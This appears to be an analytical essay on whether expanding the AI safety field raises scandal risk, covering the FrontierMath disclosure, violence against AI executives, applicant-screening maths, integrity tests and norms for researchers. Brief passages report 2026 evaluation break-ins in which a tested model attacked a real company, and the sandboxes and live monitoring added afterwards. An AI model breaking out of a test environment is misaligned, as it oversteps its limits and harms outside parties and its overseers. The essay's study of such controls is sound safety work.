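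When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it solved only about 10% of the problems. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating. But because OpenAI had access to the answers, sceptics could easily suspect it, and the late disclosure made Epoch's reassurances less convincing than they would have been in November.

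This case falls between the fraud and the honest errors in the retraction study. Epoch didn't invent any results, but it withheld information readers needed to judge them. Nobody has reliably measured how much trust Epoch lost, or whether other groups lost any. They might have, because many evaluators rely on AI companies for money or access to models, and the break-ins during the 2026 evaluations gave outsiders another reason to ask how independent those evaluators are.

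Epoch's leaders negotiated the contract, so a larger number of junior researchers in the field wouldn't have made the problem more likely. A relatively junior person helped make it public. Hussinger and Pellens's warning applies because people in that position are less likely to speak up if they expect to share the blame.

### Violence and threats

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a document in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of AI executives, and he had written online about the risk AI poses to humanity. These were still allegations when Transformer described them. Police also arrested two other people over a shooting at the house within 48 hours of the first attack, then released them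 while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

The suspect's reported link to organised AI safety was slight. He had posted 34 messages over about two years on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack. This account does not connect him to a research organisation, a fellowship or a grant. Still, researchers who say that AI could kill everyone can't choose who hears them, and a critic could say that he took the field's warnings seriously.

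An earlier case came closer to the research field. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, who had spent decades in television and video production, as its director of public engagement. It parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies down. He hurt nobody, but he was speaking for the cause, and a respected organisation had chosen him as its public voice. Organisations that want to reach beyond technical experts will hire more people with similar backgrounds, and some of them will have made statements their employers don't know about.

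It isn't clear that the attack on Altman's house reduced public support for the field. Many social media users celebrated it, while people in AI safety condemned it. Online comments are poor evidence of what most people think, and lawmakers may judge the attack differently. A survey that asked people about AI safety researchers before and after such an attack would be better evidence.

Transformer argues that a broader movement would make violence less likely, because political organising gives angry people something better to do. It points out that decades of climate activism, much of it equally alarming in tone, haven't led to the violence one might expect. The argument is plausible, but the climate and AI movements differ in many ways. An appeal that reaches millions can also reach someone who would never join a campaign group and who acts alone. This risk comes from public messages about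 AI, so admitting more people to research programmes should have little effect on it.

### Distrust of a small and closed field

Keeping the field small wouldn't necessarily protect its reputation, because outsiders also distrust small groups that seem to answer only to each other. Interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared academics' early attitude to AI safety with suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Publishing on their own forums and skipping peer review let safety researchers move faster, but it lost them some of the credibility that universities and journals provide. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, the main complaints included "being too insular".

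The field's closeness to AI companies makes this worse. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said in the same survey that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect that something had gone wrong. A former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington think effective altruists "are the devil", while Silicon Valley sees them as left-wing regulators. Neither view depends on a fraud or an attack, so better behaviour by individuals wouldn't remove it.

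Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, is not convinced that opening up would help. He considers expert credibility one of the field's strongest assets and worries that a badly run popular movement could ruin it. He admits that a wide gap in understanding separates people who think of themselves as insiders from everyone else, and says he has no solution. His concern is mainly about mass campaigning and applies less to hiring academics who already have credibility elsewhere.

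Whether growth protects a field depends on how the effect of a scandal changes with the field's size. Suppose each member does one unit of good, one member in 1,000 causes a scandal, and each scandal reduces the value of everyone's work by 10%. If the reductions simply add up, a field of n people has an expected value of

n − n²/10,000

This total peaks at 5,000 people. Beyond that, the harm the next recruit might do to everyone else's reputation outweighs the good they are expected to do. But if each scandal removes a smaller share of the field's value as the field grows, from 10% at 1,000 people to 2% at 5,000, the field loses 10% at any size and every recruit adds something.

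The retraction study suggests that size alone doesn't provide this protection. Most of the damage occurred in crowded fields, where many papers addressed nearly the same topic, while papers in more diffuse fields lost few citations or none. Damage was also greater in "hot" fields, where a large share of the papers were recent. Related papers in hot fields lost 14.4% of their citations, compared with 3.4% elsewhere. AI safety is growing so fast that it probably more closely resembles the hot fields.

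If AI safety works in a similar way, another thousand recruits from the same courses, with the same funder and the same few employers, would make a scandal more likely without giving outsiders any new reason to judge people separately. Recruits who join university departments, government institutes or independently funded groups would do more to limit the damage from any one person, but would be harder for the field's present leaders to supervise.

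## Whether screening and norms can limit harm without losing talent

People who will do serious harm are rare, and a test for a rare trait mostly flags people who don't have it. Programmes that recruit widely therefore can't rely on screening to turn away only those few.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose 10,000 people apply to work in AI safety and 10 of them would do severe harm. A screen that catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other applicants would flag about 508 people. Only eight of the people flagged, or less than 2%, would do severe harm.

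If 100 of the applicants are exceptional and the screen flags them as often as other harmless applicants, the field loses five of them. The field loses 15 if the screen flags them three times as often, perhaps because exceptional people tend to be unconventional.

Let H be the harm that one dangerous recruit would do and B the good that one exceptional recruit would do. If we count only these two groups, the first screen is worth using when

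8 × H > 5 × B

So H has to be more than about 0.6 times B for the screen to be worth using. If the screen loses 15 exceptional people, H has to be more than 1.9 times B. Someone who thinks the worst recruits do as much harm as the best do good should therefore accept the first screen and reject the second.

The screen also flags about 495 ordinary applicants. If each would have done a hundredth as much good as an exceptional recruit, rejecting them all loses about as much good as rejecting five exceptional people, and the two thresholds rise to about 1.2 and 2.5. A programme with more good applicants than places avoids most of this loss, because another good applicant can fill each place.

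Rejected applicants can also try elsewhere. If a harmful applicant approaches three programmes that screen independently, there is a 49% chance that at least one will miss the danger, compared with 20% for a single programme. The chance that all three wrongly flag an exceptional applicant is about 1 in 8,000. If the programmes share a blacklist and reject anyone flagged by any of them, they stop 99% of the harmful applicants but lose 14% of the exceptional ones. Real programmes would probably fall in between, since assessors tend to distrust the same sorts of people.

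### What selection tests can predict

No known test performs nearly as well as the screen in this example. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) that the usual ways of choosing employees are still useful but predict performance considerably less well than researchers had thought.

A statistical correction made the earlier estimates too high. Employers can measure performance only among the people they hire. If they hired those people for their high test scores, the scores cover a narrow range, which makes the test look less accurate than it is. Researchers corrected for this, but they often applied a large correction to studies that needed little or none. About 80% of the studies tested existing employees, and employers had almost never hired them on the basis of that test alone.

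Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, revised estimates of how strongly hiring methods correlate with job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Structured interviews, which follow a fixed plan, have the highest correlation at 0.42. Tests of job knowledge have a correlation of 0.40, and samples of the work itself 0.33. The correlation for unstructured interviews is only 0.19, half the earlier estimate. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, a candidate who scores in the top half on a structured interview has about a 64% chance of performing in the top half, compared with 56% for an unstructured interview and 50% for a coin toss.

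Work samples and knowledge tests are two of the best ways to select people, but they don't suit recruits who will learn the job after they arrive. Many people who join AI safety through an open course still have to learn the job, so selectors know least about the recruits a wider search adds.

Predicting performance is also different from predicting harm. A test that finds productive researchers finds people with more influence, which makes both very good and very harmful outcomes more likely unless those people also have better judgement.

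Integrity tests are closer to what a screen for harm would need. Employers use these questionnaires to predict theft, absence and other misconduct. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, combined 104 studies and found a correlation of 0.32 between test scores and misconduct. The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct but only 0.15 when researchers used employers' records. Someone who lies on the test may also lie about later misconduct, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to concealed wrongdoing, although records miss a lot of misconduct.

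The correlation with job performance was also higher in studies by the tests' publishers (0.27) than in studies by others (0.12). Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, replied that Van Iddekinge and colleagues had used only part of the available data and had included scales that weren't integrity tests. An earlier analysis of 665 results, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, had found a correlation of 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of performance. Its report version, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, also reports that the tests predict disruptive behaviour in general better than theft alone, which is discouraging for predicting one specific and much rarer kind of act.

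Suppose that misconduct among the 10,000 applicants follows a bell curve, that the 10 harmful applicants are the worst 0.1%, and that such a test flags the 5% with the worst scores. To catch eight of the 10, the test would need a correlation with misconduct of nearly 0.7. The table again counts only harmful and exceptional applicants.

| Correlation with misconduct | Harmful applicants caught, on average | H must exceed | H must exceed, if the screen loses 15 exceptional people |
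|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 8 | 0.6 × B | 1.9 × B |
| 0.32 | 2.75 | 1.8 × B | 5.5 × B |
| 0.15 | 1.25 | 4 × B | 12 × B |

Employers can still have good reason to use a weak test. In *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, Sackett says the case for integrity tests depends on whether a workforce chosen with them misbehaves less overall than one chosen without them. A small average improvement helps a shop that loses a little stock to many employees much more than it helps a field that fears one disaster.

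Even an excellent integrity test would miss most of the harms that have occurred in AI safety. It might have flagged Bankman-Fried, but there would have been no reason to flag the researchers who developed RLHF or the staff who left a test computer connected to the internet, because they weren't trying to deceive or steal from anyone.

### Tests for malevolence

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) focus on people who would knowingly do harm. They define malevolence as very high levels of at least some of narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). They argue that dictators such as Stalin and Mao had these traits, and that someone like them in control of advanced AI could do permanent damage.

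Psychologists mostly measure the traits with interviews and questionnaires, so a clever person can hide them by lying. They have also studied psychopaths mainly in prisons, so they know least about those who control their impulses well enough to avoid getting caught. Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that are hard to manipulate. They suggest interviewing former colleagues, running background checks like those for a security clearance and, eventually, measuring how people's brains respond to others' suffering.

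Proponents of screening raise several objections themselves. A manipulative person can charm or bribe former colleagues, and a government could brand its opponents as psychopaths. Tests might discriminate against people for traits they can't change, and any test will wrongly flag some people and miss others. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours rates work on these risks as "sometimes recommended" and says it knows of fewer promising opportunities there than in its top priorities.

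Althaus and Baumann intend such tests for heads of government, chief executives and other powerful people, among whom they think malevolent traits may be more common than in the general population. If five out of 100 candidates for powerful posts were malevolent, a test as accurate as the original screen would flag about nine people, four of them malevolent. That is nearly half of those flagged, compared with under 2% of flagged applicants. Leaders also have longer records to check.

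Without reliable tests, people judge character by informal signs, which can mislead. In *What just happened?*, Ngo says people in AI safety often treated donations and sacrifices such as veganism as evidence that someone deserved trust, and he cites Bankman-Fried as proof that altruism and integrity are very different. He thinks criticising powerful people when few others will is much stronger evidence. A funder could check whether a candidate to lead an organisation has done this, but most applicants to an introductory course have never had the opportunity.

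### Limiting what one person can do

An organisation can make it hard for anyone to do harm alone, instead of trying to predict who will. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend two principles that safety engineers use in other industries. Least privilege means giving people only the access they need for a task, and separation of duties means that nobody can control or misuse a system alone. In a research group, a new fellow might start with public models, gain access to models without safeguards after some months of supervised work, and still need a colleague's approval before connecting a test to the internet.

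Mistakes in checking actions do less harm than mistakes in judging people. Suppose researchers plan 10,000 six-month projects, 10 of them dangerous. A check stops eight of the dangerous projects and wrongly delays 5% of the rest by two weeks. Those delays total about 19 years of project time, and at half a day per check, the reviews take about 22 working years. Together, the delays and reviews equal less than 1% of the 5,000 years of research, and no exceptional person has to leave the field.

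After the 2026 break-ins, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI mostly added controls on actions, such as stricter sandboxes and live monitoring. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing a severe alert causes some short, needless pauses but gives a better chance of stopping a real attack. These controls would work equally well whether a beginner or a department head ran the test, provided that neither could switch them off.

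Training programmes such as MATS rely more on supervision. A mentor can catch a beginner's mistakes, but a fellow who notices a mistake by the mentor may hesitate to point it out if they need a reference from that mentor.

Complaint channels can partly correct this imbalance. Suppose a leader is concealing something serious from 20 colleagues, each with a 30% chance of noticing. If one in 10 of those who notice would report it, there is a 46% chance that anyone does. If half would, the chance is 96%. Larger organisations have more potential witnesses, which helps as long as reporting is safe. Hussinger and Pellens's work on guilt by association suggests it often isn't. A channel also needs a fair way to reject false accusations, or people will use it against rivals.

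Disclosing funding lets outsiders act as a check too. If research groups had to name a project's funders from the start, Epoch couldn't have signed a contract that hid OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. Some funders might withdraw, but readers would know who funded the work.

### Review before publication

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, began to keep its research private by default. Ngo says MIRI was worried about helping to advance AI capabilities. Withholding research by default holds back hazards that researchers would otherwise publish without noticing, but useful results can also stay hidden because nobody makes the case for releasing them, and outsiders can't correct errors in work they never see.

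Outsiders find it hard to credit people for withholding research. In *What just happened?*, Ngo contrasted MIRI with Dario Amodei, who he said had been unwilling to withhold even a paper on how language models improve with scale. Ngo later retracted the claim because of additional evidence.

Biologists have used outside review for longer. In late 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. The board accepted revised versions a few months later, and both papers appeared in 2012. The viruses existed by the time the board saw the papers, so it could influence only what other people learned. In 2017 the US health department adopted a framework for reviewing the riskiest work of this kind before funding it. The timing of review also matters for AI evaluations, because a model can attack a real company during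 a test, long before anyone writes a paper about it.

Guest and colleagues also recommend early review. Applicants for alignment funding would have to explain how their work reduces risk rather than just making AI more useful, and critics would look for ways it could backfire. Guest and colleagues warn that people who want to advance capabilities can present their work as safety research, especially to large programmes with vague criteria. But reviewers may disagree about which projects pass. Some reviewers of Guest and colleagues' own report disagreed with its examples of work that reduces risk more than it increases usefulness.

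Guest and colleagues suggest that when findings could help both safety and capabilities, researchers consider sharing them only with people building safeguards, perhaps through a government AI safety institute. They concede that this makes findings harder to check and build on, and that it often won't be appropriate. They also want researchers to state whether a method is likely to keep working as AI becomes more capable, and governments to consider paying outside experts to assess claims about alignment research. These steps would help counter false assurance, which secrecy tends to make worse.

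Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk Sheet, a form on which researchers analyse how their own paper affects catastrophic risks. It takes little effort to fill in and may prompt someone to think of a danger they had missed. But researchers assessing their own work have an incentive to emphasise its benefits, as they do when they write impact statements for conferences.

### The principle of conformity

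Review by several people also counters the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity is that people who could each take or block an action alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to reduce the curse. They could discuss the action with the others, lower their own estimate of its value, or follow a majority vote or an institution with the authority to decide.

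If five people each have an independent 16% chance of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, and any of them can act alone, there is a 58% chance that somebody will. If they act only when at least three agree that the action is good, the chance falls to 3%.

Conformity does harm when the whole group makes the same error. Suppose the action would do one unit of good, but everyone has learned the same bad argument against it, which lowers each person's estimate by two units. Each person then has a 16% chance of supporting it. A majority would approve the action 3% of the time, whereas if each person could act alone, at least one would take it 58% of the time. Deference can also keep a discredited practice going, as with the European guideline on beta-blockers.

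A general rule against acting without the group's support could also strengthen the fear of criticising powerful people, which Ngo blames for much of what went wrong in AI safety. It makes more sense to require that support only for actions that nobody can undo, such as releasing a method of attack, and to leave people free to publish criticism, which others can answer. Whom people consult also matters, because someone at an AI company who asks only colleagues may learn more about the company's interests than about the risk.

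### Ngo's norms

Ngo doesn't want a central body to judge researchers, because he thinks no institution is reliable enough. In *What just happened?* he asks individuals to demand honest public discussion of past decisions, and to consider people's willingness to take part in it when choosing whom to work for, fund or associate with.

He first proposes that people choose as if they were deciding for many others as well as themselves, because others may copy them or reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning. He also thinks underestimating one's influence is worse than overestimating it. He compares arguments about marginal impact to an investor promising to ride a stock market bubble and sell before it bursts, without accounting for how many others have the same plan.

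Suppose the first safety-minded employee at an AI company does 10 units of good, and each further one does half as much good as the one before. Each of them also does 2 units of harm by speeding up the company's work. Someone who joins alone does 8 units of good on balance. If 20 people follow the same reasoning, together they do about 20 units of good and 40 of harm.

In this example, the best number of people to join is three. If everyone assumes that 19 others will copy them, nobody joins, and the world loses 11.5 units of net benefit. Ngo accepts that the principle is blunt, particularly for people in unusual situations. He would still rather apply it too much than too little, because someone who gives up some benefit in this way becomes easier to trust.

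For more complicated decisions, Ngo wants people to state their cruxes, meaning the beliefs that would change the decision if they proved false, and then to admit when events disprove those beliefs or announce that their cruxes have changed. His example is Amodei's intention that Anthropic wouldn't advance capabilities. Ngo argues that if Amodei had discussed it publicly, employees and outsiders could have responded much more easily when the company began to push the frontier. He wants individuals to make such statements because nobody in particular has to answer for a group's statement.

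This norm takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to predict who is dangerous. Its weakness is that people can choose vague cruxes. Someone who says "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously" has committed to almost nothing. Colleagues could check a more specific crux, such as "I will leave if the company releases a model that has failed its own safety test."

Ngo also thinks that people who want to improve the world must sometimes give up money, prestige or power. Jan Kulveit doubts that most people can keep doing this. He says that people who follow the incentives gradually come to believe that the rewarding choice is harmless or even helpful, and seldom decide to do harm for money. Being intelligent only helps them justify the choice better. He would rather change the incentives than depend on sacrifice. Another commenter replies that he could very likely earn 10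 times his income in a capabilities job, but wants to stay alive more than he wants a few million dollars. Kulveit believes that he and some tens of people he knows can reason this way without fooling themselves. A group that small may set an example, but it can't staff a field of more than a thousand people.

Kulveit also points out that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for integrity, became well known partly because he joined OpenAI and then left. Someone who refused to join might have shown more foresight, but few people would have noticed.

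### Controls on senior figures

Most of the serious cases in AI safety involve established people and organisations, and many controls become weaker as a person rises.

| Control | When it would bind a senior figure |
|---|---|
| Screening at entry | Rarely, because it happens years before the person has influence |
| Supervision | When a board or funder can overrule or remove the person |
| Publication review | When the reviewers don't depend on the author for work or money |
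| Containment checks | When the person can't switch them off or approve an exception alone |
| Funding disclosure | When funders or publishers require it for every project |
| Complaint channels | When complaints go to someone outside the person's control |
| Stated cruxes | When staff or donors are prepared to leave if the person ignores them |

A funder can impose conditions on the people it pays, but those conditions would not have restrained Bankman-Fried, who was the funder. The head of an AI company presents a similar problem. Guest and colleagues use the term "bad principal" problem for cases where the person or organisation that controls an AI system wants to misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung go further, writing that plausibly no human can be trusted with the power that controlling a far superhuman AI would bring. If they are right, even a perfect test for malevolence wouldn't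 make it safe to give one person that much power.

Guest and colleagues therefore propose external controls for this problem. Governments could license the development of powerful models, refuse licences to people likely to misuse them, and control access to the largest computing clusters. These rules would apply equally to chief executives and new recruits. But Guest and colleagues caution that restricting access to computing power might also concentrate power among those who still have access.
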